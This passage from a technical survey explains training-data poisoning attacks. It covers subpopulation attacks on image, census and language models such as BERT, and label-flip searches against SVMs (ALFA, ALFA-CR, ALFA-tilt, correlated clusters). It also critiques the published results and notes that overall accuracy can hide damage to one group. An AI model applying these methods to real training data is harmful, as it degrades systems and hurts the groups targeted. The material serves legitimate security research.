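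The attacker first chooses a group to target, using one of two methods. FeatureMatch selects all examples that share the same values of certain features or annotations, such as education, race and gender. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a surrogate model on a separate dataset, compresses its last-layer representation of each example to ten numbers, and uses k-means to sort the examples into 100 clusters, any of which can be the target.

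Next, the attacker picks the one wrong label that gives the highest loss for the whole group. The attacker then draws members of the group from the separate dataset, gives them this label and adds them to the victim's training data. The size of the attack, r, is the ratio of added examples to group members already in the training set. At r = 1, the group has as many wrong labels as right ones.

An attacker needs more mislabeled examples to outnumber the correct labels by adding new examples than by flipping existing labels, because adding examples leaves the correct labels in place. With 100 correct labels, the attacker would have to add 101 wrong ones or flip 51.

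After training on the combined data, the researchers measured two quantities on new test examples. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. The table gives ClusterMatch's averages, in percentage points, over the five groups with the highest target damage. VGG-16 is an image network, BERT is a language model, UTKFace contains photographs of faces, IMDB contains film reviews, and Adult contains census records for predicting income.

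| Data and model | Target damage, r = 0.5 | Target damage, r = 1 | Target damage, r = 2 | Collateral damage, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, BERT, last layers trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
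| IMDB, BERT, all layers trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Adult, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

In the worst case, the attack raised error on a single CIFAR-10 group by 74 points. Jagielski and colleagues give the number of added images as 126 in one place, but their results table lists the group's average size as 144. Either way, the attack added only about half a percent to a training set of 25,000 images. These figures describe the most vulnerable groups, and an attacker targeting a particular group may achieve much less. Even at r = 2, when wrong labels outnumbered right ones two to one, no group's accuracy fell to zero.

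ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. On Adult at r = 2, the average target damage for the five worst-hit groups was 36.7 points with ClusterMatch and 19.5 with FeatureMatch. But an attacker is more likely to care about groups defined by features. One FeatureMatch attack lowered the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school.

The damage depended heavily on the representation used to cluster the images. When the researchers clustered the CIFAR-10 images by raw pixels, the attack on the small network caused 18.7 points of target damage at r = 1, compared with 32.7 for clusters from the network's last layer. When they attacked VGG-16 with clusters from a different network, ResNet-50, target damage fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. Flips seem to reinforce one another most when the examples are close together in the features that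 the victim's model learns, which may have little to do with how similar the images look.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist this attack. Suppose the data consist of k separate groups and the learner predicts each group's label from that group's examples alone. The smallest group has at most 1/k of the training examples. If the attacker adds an equal number with the opposite label, the learner can only guess, as in the single-point example. With a thousand groups, an attack of 0.1% of the training data is enough. The proof doesn't cover defenders with other information, such as a trusted validation set with examples from every group. It also doesn't cover learners that use examples from outside the group, as real models do.

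### Why some groups are easier to attack than others

How much a model draws on outside examples explains much of the variation between groups. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) splits an attack into two steps. The attacker first finds a target model that already makes the desired errors, then adds examples until the victim's training produces a similar model. At each step, the attacker adds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.

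For models with a convex training problem, such as SVMs, Suya and colleagues prove a limit on the gap that remains after T additions. The gap is the largest amount by which the trained model's loss can exceed the target model's loss on any possible example, and it is at most

(R(T) + D) / (cT)

where c is a constant, R(T) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, and D is the extra loss of the target model on the clean training data, compared with the clean model. A target model with a small D is easier to reach, because the clean examples do less to pull the victim's model back.

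This suggests why simple relabelling can be effective against a well-separated group. If a model can misclassify the group without making many other errors, D is small. Mislabelled members of the group are also useful examples to add, since they have a high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the target model. They may not be the best choice, because the proof is for an attacker who can add any example.

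A linear model often cannot change its predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere, and attacking one region can take many poisoned examples. Suya and colleagues attacked a cluster of low-income people in the Adult data, all of whom a linear SVM trained on clean data classified correctly. Adding 1,866 examples, equal to 12% of the training set, reduced accuracy on the cluster to 0.5%. With a fifth as many, accuracy was still 98.4%. They calculated that any attack of this kind would need at least about 1,667 examples to produce a model as close to their target, so a better method could not have needed many fewer.

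Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, used the same attack to compare thousands of groups. They attacked linear SVMs on 1,430 artificial datasets and on the Adult dataset, and measured how many examples they had to add, relative to the size of the clean training set, to make the model misclassify half of a group. Most groups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied widely between groups when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, the easiest group shown required adding just over 5% of the training set size, and the hardest just under 36%.

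Rose and colleagues found that, on both the artificial data and Adult, the difficulty of an attack correlated strongly with the extra loss of the best available target model, the D in the formula above. It did not correlate strongly with the group's size or with the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group. A group close to the decision boundary can still be hard to attack if confidently classified examples surround it, because the boundary cannot reach the group without passing through them. In one case, attacking the same group took 87 added examples with a good target model and 647 with a poor one, so the apparent difficulty also depends on how well the attacker chooses the target model.

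Vulnerability is harder to predict from a description of the group. In the Adult data, Rose and colleagues looked at low-income groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly. Groups were easier to attack if more people with the same features had high incomes, presumably because those examples already moved the model toward the prediction the attacker wanted. Even among groups with similar shares of high earners, the difficulty varied widely. The attack needed to add examples equal to 7% of the training set for women in clerical jobs recorded as "not in family", but 2% for those recorded as "unmarried".

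### Larger models

Flexible models can change their predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere, so they should be more vulnerable to concentrated flips. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that they are, since target damage at r = 1 was about twice as high for VGG-16 as for the small network. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in 1,626 experiments in *Fragile Giants*. They flipped existing labels instead of adding examples, and used annotations to define the groups. Here r is again the ratio of wrong to right labels in the group, so r = 2 means that they flipped two thirds of the group's labels.

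At r = 2, average target damage was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments (online comments) and 22% higher on CelebA (celebrity photographs). At r = 1, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. The pattern did not hold for every group. On CivilComments at r = 2, the largest model, DistilBERT, was less accurate than the smallest, BERT Tiny, on 21 of the 32 groups. All of these models are very small compared with current language models, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

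Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a CivilComments group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, flipping two thirds of the labels raised the error by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for BERT Medium. For the largest groups, the damage was nearly the same for every model, probably because the attack changed so many labels that even the less flexible models fit them.

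The smallest groups were hard to damage with any model. Their average target damage was about 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even though wrong labels outnumbered right ones in the strongest attacks. If all 11 neighbours came from the group, a nearest-neighbour classifier would be wrong about 88% of the time at r = 2. The damage was probably lower because members of a small annotated group are not one another's nearest neighbours in the model's features. A few photographs of people with the same age and hair colour may be scattered among many correctly labelled ones that outvote them. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the differences between datasets. Damage to a group with 3% of the training data was up to 80 points on Adult, where the model receives the defining features directly, but only about 25 on CelebA, where it has to infer them from the image.

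Larger groups suffered more damage in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, but Rose and colleagues found no strong link between group size and vulnerability. The two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues flipped a fixed share of each group's labels, so larger groups had more labels flipped. Rose and colleagues counted how many examples they had to add, regardless of group size, and tested only linear models.

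### Damage that average accuracy hides

If a group makes up a share s of the test data, then

fall in overall accuracy = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

Without collateral damage, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than s, even if the model misclassifies the entire group. For the five worst CIFAR-10 groups with VGG-16, s was about 0.7%, so 61.6 points of target damage lowered overall accuracy by less than half a point. The average collateral damage of 1.3 points contributed almost three times as much to the drop, so someone monitoring only overall accuracy would mostly have seen the attack's side effects.

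*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) gives an example with a rare class. Dahme trained a network to recognize vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. He then changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car". The network's overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the change.

Dahme reports that the attacked network classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, compared with about 0% for the clean network, but this doesn't show that the flips did that much damage. If the clean network had recognized nearly all trucks, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy stayed the same, so either the clean network already confused most trucks with something other than cars, or the attacked network became better at other classes. The clean network's accuracy on trucks would settle the question, but Dahme doesn't give it. A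 model that always answered "car" would be about 84.4% accurate, so an overall accuracy of 87.6% is weak evidence of how well the clean network recognized rare vehicles.

The results also call for caution because the strongest attack in the table reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, but the training set contained only about 182 trucks. Flipping 48 labels would change about 26% of the truck labels and leave the rest correct, so a collapse would also depend on the trucks having many cars among their neighbours. That is possible when cars are so common, but Dahme did not test it.

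Per-class accuracy would reveal the loss of a whole class, as Dahme points out, but it is less useful when the target is a small group within a class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each class had about 2,500 training images, and the five worst groups for VGG-16 averaged 181 images. If such a group belonged entirely to one class, 61.6 points of target damage would lower that class's accuracy by about 4.5 points, and that figure would not show that the errors were concentrated in 7% of the class's images.

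## Searching by relaxation, gradients and rotation of the boundary

An attacker who targets a known group can relabel its members, but one who wants a high overall error has to search for a damaging set of flips. Trying every set is impractical. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), tried it with 20 flips among 300 training examples, which allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. So nobody knows how close the faster searches come to the worst case, even on a problem of this size.

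Three of these faster searches, ALFA, ALFA-CR and ALFA-tilt, attack SVMs. Each takes the clean training set, the SVM's settings and the flip budget L, and returns the same examples with L labels changed. They differ in how they choose which labels to flip. The "CR" in ALFA-CR stands for continuous relaxation, not correlation.

### ALFA: alternating between flips and boundary

ALFA, short for adversarial label flip attack, comes from the 2012 paper. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replace the attacker's two-level problem with a single minimization. Let z be the labels after the attack, f the classifier trained on z, and f_y the classifier trained on the true labels. ALFA looks for the z that minimizes

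½ ‖w‖² + C × (hinge loss of f on z − hinge loss of f_y on z)

where w holds the weights of f. A good set of flips therefore has a large loss under the clean classifier and a small loss under the tainted one.

The loss under the clean classifier is a sum over the examples, so each flip contributes to it independently of the others. Flips interact through the loss under the tainted classifier, because one boundary has to fit all the wrong labels together with the remaining correct ones. It can do this only if the wrong labels follow a pattern that the boundary can separate.

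The objective never compares f with the true labels of the flipped points, so it doesn't directly measure the error the attacker wants to raise. With a very flexible kernel, f could fit each flipped point by changing its predictions only in a small region around that point, and still make few errors on new data. The ½ ‖w‖² term discourages this but does not rule it out.

To search for z, ALFA gives each example a variable qᵢ, which is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it stays. Each example also has four losses. Under the clean classifier, the loss is ξᵢ⁰ with the true label and ξᵢ¹ with the flipped label. Under the tainted classifier, the corresponding losses are εᵢ⁰ and εᵢ¹. The objective becomes

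½ ‖w‖² + C Σ [(1 − qᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + qᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)]

Requiring every qᵢ to be exactly 0 or 1 makes this an integer program, which is NP-hard in general. ALFA instead allows any value between 0 and 1, as if a label could flip partly, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the true labels, compute every ξᵢ⁰ and ξᵢ¹, and set every εᵢ⁰ and εᵢ¹ to zero.
2. Hold the ε values fixed and choose the best q within the budget. This is a linear program.
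3. Hold q fixed, refit the boundary and compute new ε values. This is a quadratic program, the same kind of problem as ordinary SVM training. Each example enters twice, once with each label, with weights 1 − qᵢ and qᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solution stops changing.
5. Flip the L labels with the largest qᵢ.

The linear program has a simple solution. When the losses are fixed, moving qᵢ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by

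dᵢ = (εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹) − (εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰)

which is the flip cost of example i. The best choice is to set qᵢ to 1 for the L examples with the lowest flip costs and to 0 for the rest. If fewer than L costs are negative, this step leaves part of the budget unused. Fractional values are never needed as long as every flip uses the same amount of budget. Relaxing the variables therefore loses nothing in this step, and ALFA can miss the best set only because it alternates between flips and boundary.

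The table shows two passes for six invented points and a budget of two flips. The products yᵢ f(xᵢ) use the true labels.

| Point | Product, clean boundary | Flip cost, first pass | Product after refitting | Flip cost, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | **−4.0** | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 2.5 | **−3.5** | −0.5 | **−4.5** |
| C | 1.8 | −2.8 | −0.6 | **−4.0** |
| D | 1.2 | −2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
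| E | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| F | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The first pass flips A and B. The refitted boundary puts B on the side of its wrong label, leaves A on the side of its true one, and misclassifies C, whose label is still correct. Under the clean boundary, C had a loss of 0 with its true label and 2.8 with its flipped label. After refitting, these losses are 1.6 and 0.4, so the flip cost of C is (0.4 − 2.8) − (1.6 − 0), or −4.0. The second pass returns A to its true label and flips C instead, because the boundary has moved to put C on the side of its wrong label.

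In the first pass, every ε is zero, so the costs depend only on the clean classifier. No real boundary could produce these zeros, because the hinge losses for a point's two possible labels always add up to at least 2. ALFA needs artificial starting values because, if it started with the clean boundary's own losses, every flip would cost exactly zero and the linear program would have no basis for choosing one set over another.

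With the zeros in place, the flip cost is ξᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ¹, which falls as a point's product rises. The first pass therefore picks the points farthest from the boundary on their correct side. In the 200-point example earlier, flipping the 20 points deepest inside their classes hardly changed the averaging classifier's error, so this first choice can be poor. Later passes can improve it if the refitted boundary happens to tilt slightly. The tilt lowers the flip cost of points it moves towards the wrong side, and flipping those points can tilt the boundary further.

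After the first refit, neither step can raise the objective. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that ALFA usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds, and that an unoptimized MATLAB program took about 3 seconds with 300 examples. But the search stops at any set that neither step can improve on its own. Refitting moves the boundary to suit the current flips, which tends to keep their loss low in the next pass. ALFA can therefore settle early on a mediocre set, and it has only one starting point.

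### What ALFA achieved in the 2012 experiments

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on two artificial datasets with two features each. A straight line separates the classes in one, and a parabola separates them in the other. They trained each SVM on 100 examples, flipped 20 labels, and measured the error on 800 test examples. They compared ALFA with flipping the labels of random points, the points nearest the boundary, or the points farthest from it. The table gives the test error.

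| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Farthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear kernel | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight line, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear kernel | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA did the most damage in every row. Its advantage was largest for the RBF kernel on the parabola, where it raised the error by about 36 points, compared with about 8 for farthest-first flips. For the linear kernel on the parabola, ALFA turned the boundary by almost 90 degrees.

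They then used ten real datasets to count how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM's error reached 50%, averaging over 60 repetitions. The test data contained equal numbers of both classes, so random guessing would also give a 50% error. The next table averages the results over the ten datasets, for training sets of 200 examples.

| Strategy | Flip rate needed, linear kernel | Flip rate needed, RBF kernel |
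|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Farthest first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets at all three training set sizes that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried. They conclude that it also needs fewer flips than the other strategies with the linear kernel, but their results don't fully support this. With 200 training examples, farthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets and the same number on a fifth, and random flips needed the fewest on the dna dataset. ALFA's first pass already picks the farthest points, so the alternation seems to have added little for flat boundaries at these large budgets. The researchers report that ALFA has an advantage over farthest-first at smaller budgets.

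The low flip rates for the RBF kernel also reflect weak classifiers. On the covtype dataset, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels, but random flipping needed only 6.6%. Thirteen random flips among 200 labels should not ruin a good classifier, so this one was probably close to guessing before the attack. The researchers used the same value of C for every dataset, and tuning it might have produced stronger classifiers.

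More training data made the RBF classifier harder to attack. ALFA's average flip rate rose from 8.0% with 100 examples to 12.6% with 300, while for the linear kernel it fell slightly, from 29.5% to 26.0%. The researchers suggest that one flip changes an RBF boundary a lot because the points are sparse in the kernel's feature space. This fits the effect of local majorities, since a flipped point has more correctly labelled neighbours in a larger training set.

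Stopping at 50% error also favours ALFA, because with large budgets farthest-first raised the error above 50% on several datasets, while ALFA stayed near 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert consider this an advantage of ALFA, since a victim could reverse the answers of a classifier that is usually wrong. But until the victim notices, an error of 60% does more harm than one of 50%. An attacker who wants the highest possible error would prefer farthest-first in those cases.

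### ALFA-CR: following a gradient

ALFA-CR, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2015, works directly on the attacker's original objective,

V = ½ ‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ))

ALFA-CR trains the classifier on the labels z and scores it against the true labels y. To make the search smooth, it lets each label in z take any value within fixed limits, such as −1 to +1. Example j has weight αⱼzⱼ in the classifier's decision. For a given αⱼ, changing its label from 1 to 0.5 halves that weight, changing it to zero removes the weight, and changing its sign reverses the example's effect.

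The search needs the gradient of V, which gives the change in V for a small change in each label. For label j, it is

∂(½ ‖w‖²)/∂zⱼ − C Σ yᵢ ∂f_z(xᵢ)/∂zⱼ

where the sum covers the examples with yᵢ f_z(xᵢ) below 1. The first part measures how the size of the weights changes, and so how the margin narrows or widens. The second part measures how the loss changes.

The change in the classifier's output for example i has three parts:

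∂f_z(xᵢ)/∂zⱼ = αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) + Σ zₛ k(xₛ, xᵢ) ∂αₛ/∂zⱼ + ∂b/∂zⱼ

The term αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) is the direct effect of changing label j, through example j's own contribution to the score of example i. The sum accounts for the resulting changes in the weights of the margin points, indexed by s. The last term is the resulting shift in the constant b.

The margin-point weights and b must still satisfy the SVM's optimality conditions when a label changes. ALFA-CR assumes that a small enough change in a label leaves every example in its current set of reserve, margin or error points. Reserve points then keep a weight of 0 and error points keep a weight of C. Every margin point must still have a product of exactly 1 with its current label, and the signed weights αᵢzᵢ must still sum to zero. With 10 margin points, these conditions give 11 linear equations for 11 unknowns: the 10 changes in weight and the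 change in b. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) had already used this technique for an attack that inserts new training examples.

The equations hold only while the three sets stay the same. A real step can turn a reserve point into a margin point, which adds an equation and an unknown. ALFA-CR therefore has to retrain the SVM after every step to find the new sets, weights and constant before calculating the next gradient. Xiao and colleagues note that retraining can start from the previous solution to save time.

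Fixing the sets also means that a small change in a reserve point's label has no effect, so the gradient for that label is exactly zero. The zero gradient is misleading for a full flip, which can turn the point into an error point. ALFA-CR therefore leaves a reserve point's label alone until retraining moves the point into one of the other sets.

At the start of the search, the error points also have a gradient of zero. The clean SVM minimizes V, so small movements of the boundary have almost no first-order effect on V. The only exceptions are the margin points, which lie exactly at the kink in the hinge loss. At the true labels, the gradient is −αⱼyⱼ for a margin point and zero for every other point. The first step therefore pushes only the margin points' labels towards a flip, whereas ALFA starts with the points farthest from the boundary.

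The attacker needs real flips in the end, so ALFA-CR repeatedly converts soft labels into hard ones. It keeps the soft labels with the highest V found so far. In a search of N steps, it raises the number of allowed flips, p, by one every N/L steps, rounded down (every 10 steps if N = 200 and L = 20). It then ranks the labels by how far the best soft labels have moved from the true ones, flips the top p, and resets the rest to their true values. The search continues from there until p reaches L.

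The rounding can lose much of the damage because ALFA-CR limits how far each soft label can move but not how many can move at once. A soft solution may do well because 100 labels have each moved a little, and flipping only the three that moved most may have a very different effect. If later searches find no soft solution with a higher V, ALFA-CR keeps taking flips from the existing ranking, without accounting for how the earlier hard flips changed the boundary.

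### ALFA-tilt: turning the boundary

ALFA-tilt generates many candidate sets of label flips and keeps the one that turns the boundary by the largest angle. Xiao and colleagues adapted it in 2015 from a method in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which kept the set with the highest test error. That preliminary study found that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and it also proposed a more robust SVM.

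ALFA-tilt first trains an SVM on the clean data. For each example, it computes the product yᵢ f(xᵢ) and divides it by the largest such product in the training set. The result, sᵢ, measures how safely the SVM classifies the example. Next, it draws a random hyperplane by choosing random weights and a random constant for an SVM's decision function. It multiplies this function's output for each example by yᵢ and again divides by the largest value, which gives a measure of agreement, rᵢ. Each example then receives the score

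αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂rᵢ

with β₁ and β₂ both set to 0.1. ALFA-tilt flips the L examples with the lowest scores, retrains the SVM, and measures the angle between the old boundary and the new one. It repeats this N times, each time with a new random hyperplane.

Because of the first term, ALFA-tilt tends to flip reserve points, for which αᵢ/C is 0, before error points, for which it is 1. Suppose two reserve points have a safety of 0.8, but one has an agreement of 0.9 and the other −0.9. Their scores are −0.17 and 0.01, so ALFA-tilt flips the first one sooner. An error point with a safety of 0.2 and an agreement of 1 scores 0.88, so ALFA-tilt would flip it only after nearly all of the reserve points.

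The random hyperplane makes flips in both classes shift the weights in the same direction. Let u be the hyperplane's normal direction, pointing toward its positive side, and ignore its constant term. An example has high agreement when yᵢ u·xᵢ is large, as it is for positive examples far out along u and negative examples far out in the opposite direction. In the averaging classifier from the 200-point example, flipping label i moves w along u by −(2/n) yᵢ u·xᵢ. This change is negative for all the chosen examples, whatever their class, so every flip moves the weights away from u.

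When u is the second axis, this is the attack that raised the error from 15.9% to 23.2% with 40 flips. An SVM responds similarly because the flipped examples tend to become error points, whose contributions to the weight vector all act against u. If the flips were all in one class, some of their effect could be to shift the boundary instead of rotating it.

Xiao and colleagues draw the hyperplane's weights from a uniform distribution but do not give its range, which affects how random the hyperplane is. If the weights can be positive or negative, the hyperplanes face in many directions. If they lie between 0 and C, as in a real SVM, each example counts toward its own label and the result resembles the averaging classifier. In the 200-point example, such a hyperplane would usually be within 10 degrees of the clean boundary. The attack would then flip the examples deepest inside their classes,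 which barely turns the boundary when the budget is small.

The formula for choosing the best candidate also contains a mistake or a misprint. Xiao and colleagues write that ALFA-tilt maximizes

w′·w / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

where w holds the clean weights and w′ the weights after the attack. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the boundary has not turned and falls to 0 at 90 degrees. Maximizing it would select the set of flips that turns the boundary least. In the 200-point example with 40 flips, the cosine is about 0.73 for the aligned flips and 0.99 for a typical random set, so the printed rule would pick the random set. The surrounding text makes clear that the aim is to rotate the boundary as far as possible, so an implementation should minimize the cosine. The same instruction appears in the listing of the algorithm, which makes it easy to copy the error into code.

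For a curved boundary, the angle is between weight vectors in the kernel's feature space. ALFA-tilt can calculate it from the kernel values without computing those vectors.

The angle is a convenient substitute for the error because measuring it requires no test labels. Xiao and colleagues justify it with earlier work that assumes the data are spread uniformly through feature space. Real data form clusters, and a boundary can turn a long way through the empty space between them while misclassifying few points. The angle also ignores changes in b, so a set of flips that shifts the boundary across a whole class without turning it would get the lowest possible rating for damage.

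### How each search handles interactions

ALFA, ALFA-CR and ALFA-tilt capture some of the interaction between flips by retraining the SVM, though at different points in the search. They do not calculate pair terms like those in the formula for logistic regression.

ALFA refits the boundary to all its current flips, so the next set of flip scores reflects their combined effect. The linear program then adds up the scores of the new flips as if they did not affect one another. Two flips can each score well under the current boundary and still work badly together, and the problem shows up only at the next refit. But ALFA can replace every flip in a single pass, so it doesn't have to keep an early mistake.

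ALFA-CR adjusts many labels at once. Its gradient treats their effects as additive over each small step, but retraining accounts for their interactions as the soft labels move. This would handle groups of flips well if the attacker could use soft labels. However, the conversion to hard flips ranks labels one at a time, ignoring whether two labels that moved together have an effect only if both are flipped.

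ALFA-tilt accounts for interactions between flips by choosing flips that push the boundary in a shared direction, then retraining on each complete set to measure its effect. This avoids adding up individual effects, but the search can only find sets that match one of its random hyperplanes. A few dozen draws cover nearly all directions in two dimensions but not in higher dimensions, because the typical cosine between a random direction and any particular one is about 1/√d for d features. For the dna data, which have 124 features, the cosine is about 0.09, so most random hyperplanes would be almost at right angles to the most damaging direction.

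| | ALFA | ALFA-CR | ALFA-tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity it improves | Fit to wrong labels, compared with the clean classifier | Loss on the true labels, plus ½ ‖w‖² | Angle between old and new boundary |
| First labels it changes | Farthest from the boundary | Margin points | Safe points that agree with a random hyperplane |
| SVM trainings | One, plus one per round (typically 5 to 10 rounds) | About N, with N at least L | N + 1 |

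The number of times an attack has to train a classifier matters when the victim has far more than a few hundred training examples. Chang and colleagues (2023), who developed a faster label-flipping attack for tabular data, write that researchers have often overlooked the efficiency of these algorithms. ALFA usually needs the least computation of the three, but the extra computation in ALFA-CR and ALFA-tilt does not reliably lead to more damage. In the 2015 experiments on artificial data, they did better than ALFA when a straight line separated the classes and worse when a parabola did.

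## Searching by growing clusters of flips

The fourth search in the 2015 comparison, correlated clusters, builds sets of flips one label at a time and retrains the SVM to measure the effect of each possible change. Xiao and colleagues designed it to find flips that increase the error together, even if each does little alone. It needs far more computation than ALFA, ALFA-CR or ALFA-tilt. It did the most damage in several of their experiments, but not all.

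### How the search works

To score a set of flips, the search trains the SVM on the changed labels and counts its errors on the training examples, with the original labels as the truth. This is closer to what the attacker wants than the hinge loss in ALFA and ALFA-CR or the angle in ALFA-tilt. The attacker chooses how many sets to keep, M, and how many iterations to run, N. The search then proceeds as follows:

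1. Pick M training examples at random. Each becomes a set with one flip. Score each set.
2. For every set, test a random sample of one-label changes by making each change, retraining and counting errors. Each of the n labels enters the sample with probability L/n, so a set gets about L tests.
3. Find the tested change, across all the sets, that gave the most errors. Apply it to a copy of its set.
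4. If the new set has more than L flips, test the reversal of each flip and undo the one whose loss costs the least damage.
5. Score the new set, record it if it is the best so far, and test about L random changes to it.
6. Delete the worst of the M + 1 sets, along with its tested changes.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until N iterations are complete, then return the best set seen.

These steps follow the paper's pseudocode. The paper's text describes a slightly different version, which starts by measuring each flip on its own and removes weak sets only "periodically". The method always extends the most promising set found so far, so it is closer to a beam search, which keeps a few good candidates and builds on them, than to a breadth-first search, as Xiao and colleagues call it.

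The table shows three iterations for M = 2 and L = 3, using invented numbers. The search starts with the sets {17} and {52}, where the numbers identify training examples. The first set causes 4 training errors and the second causes 5.

| Iteration | Best change found | New set | Training errors | Set deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 31 to {52} | {52, 31} | 9 | {17} |
| 2 | Add 120 to {52, 31} | {52, 31, 120} | 13 | {52} |
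| 3 | Add 140 to {52, 31, 120}, then undo 52 | {31, 120, 140} | 17 | {52, 31} |

In the third iteration, the set exceeds the budget, so the search removes the flip it started from. That flip helped the search find the others, but by then it contributes the least.

### Why it helps to test flips together

In the 200-point example, the damage from a sideways attack grows roughly with the square of the total sideways push, which is the sum of yᵢxᵢ₂ over the flipped points. Suppose a set of flips already has a total push of 10, and the attacker is considering three more flips.

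| Candidate flip | Push | Squared push alone | Change in squared total when added to the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.1 | 4.4 | +46.4 |
| B | −2.1 | 4.4 | −37.6 |
| C | +1.5 | 2.3 | +32.3 |

When flips are ranked individually, A and B tie and C comes last. Retraining with the other flips in the set already made shows that C adds to the damage while B undoes much of it. The correlated clusters method never calculates a direction, but once the first few flips push the classifier one way, flips that push it the same way tend to score better in the method's tests.

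In one special case, ranking single flips is enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers SVMs with a very small C. Every training point then has the same weight, and the score of a test example t is proportional to

Σ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_t)

Flipping label i lowers this sum by 2yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_t), whatever the other labels are. To change one prediction from +1 to −1 with the fewest flips, the attacker ranks the labels by this amount and flips them, largest first, until the sum turns negative.

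But the ranking differs between test examples, so it does not solve the attacker's problem of raising the overall error. The averaging classifier in the 200-point example is this special case with a linear kernel, and coordinated flips still did much more damage there than strong but conflicting ones.

### Where the search can get stuck

Some sets of flips have no effect until they are nearly complete. If a point's 11 nearest neighbours all have the same label, an 11-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its prediction for that point after five of those labels flip and changes it after the sixth. Because the first five flips change nothing, a search that adds one label at a time finds such a group only by luck. An SVM with an RBF kernel responds more gradually, but its error count can still stay the same through several flips.

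The error count is also coarse. With 200 training examples, it changes in steps of half a percentage point. In the averaging example, flipping the label of one point far out on the second axis turns the boundary by about 1.2 degrees and raises the expected error by about 0.005 percentage points, a hundredth of one step. The count may change by an error or two, but that depends mostly on which training points lie near the boundary, so the first few choices are close to random.

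Keeping several sets gives the search more than one chance to start well, but the sets can soon become alike. Each new set is a copy of an existing one with one change, and each iteration discards the worst set. After enough iterations, all M sets may descend from the same starting flip. The pseudocode has no step that adds new random sets or protects unusual ones.

Once a set has reached the budget, adding a flip and undoing another is a swap. The search may never find an improvement that requires two swaps at once. The newly added flip may also be the least useful one, and undoing it then recreates the previous set. The search can sometimes get past a set that no single swap improves, because it keeps any new set that is better than the worst of the others, even if it is worse than the set it came from.

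Random sampling causes fewer problems. When L is 20 and n is 200, a given label has a 10% chance of being sampled for any one set, and about an 88% chance of being tested at least once over 20 successive sets.

### What the search costs

The search examines M starting sets and N later ones, with about L retrainings for each, so it needs roughly

(M + N) × L

retrainings. Xiao and colleagues do not report their values of M and N. With M = 10, N = 100 and L = 20, the total is about 2,200, compared with 6 to 11 for a typical run of ALFA.

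This leaves out the retraining needed to undo flips. When a set reaches 21 flips, one over the budget, the search retrains 21 times to find the least useful flip. A set that starts with one flip and gains one per iteration exceeds the budget at iteration 20 at the earliest, so up to 81 of the 100 iterations need this step. That adds as many as 1,701 retrainings and, with the scoring of each new set, brings the total to about 4,000. If training a small SVM takes a hundredth of a second, the search finishes in about 40 seconds.

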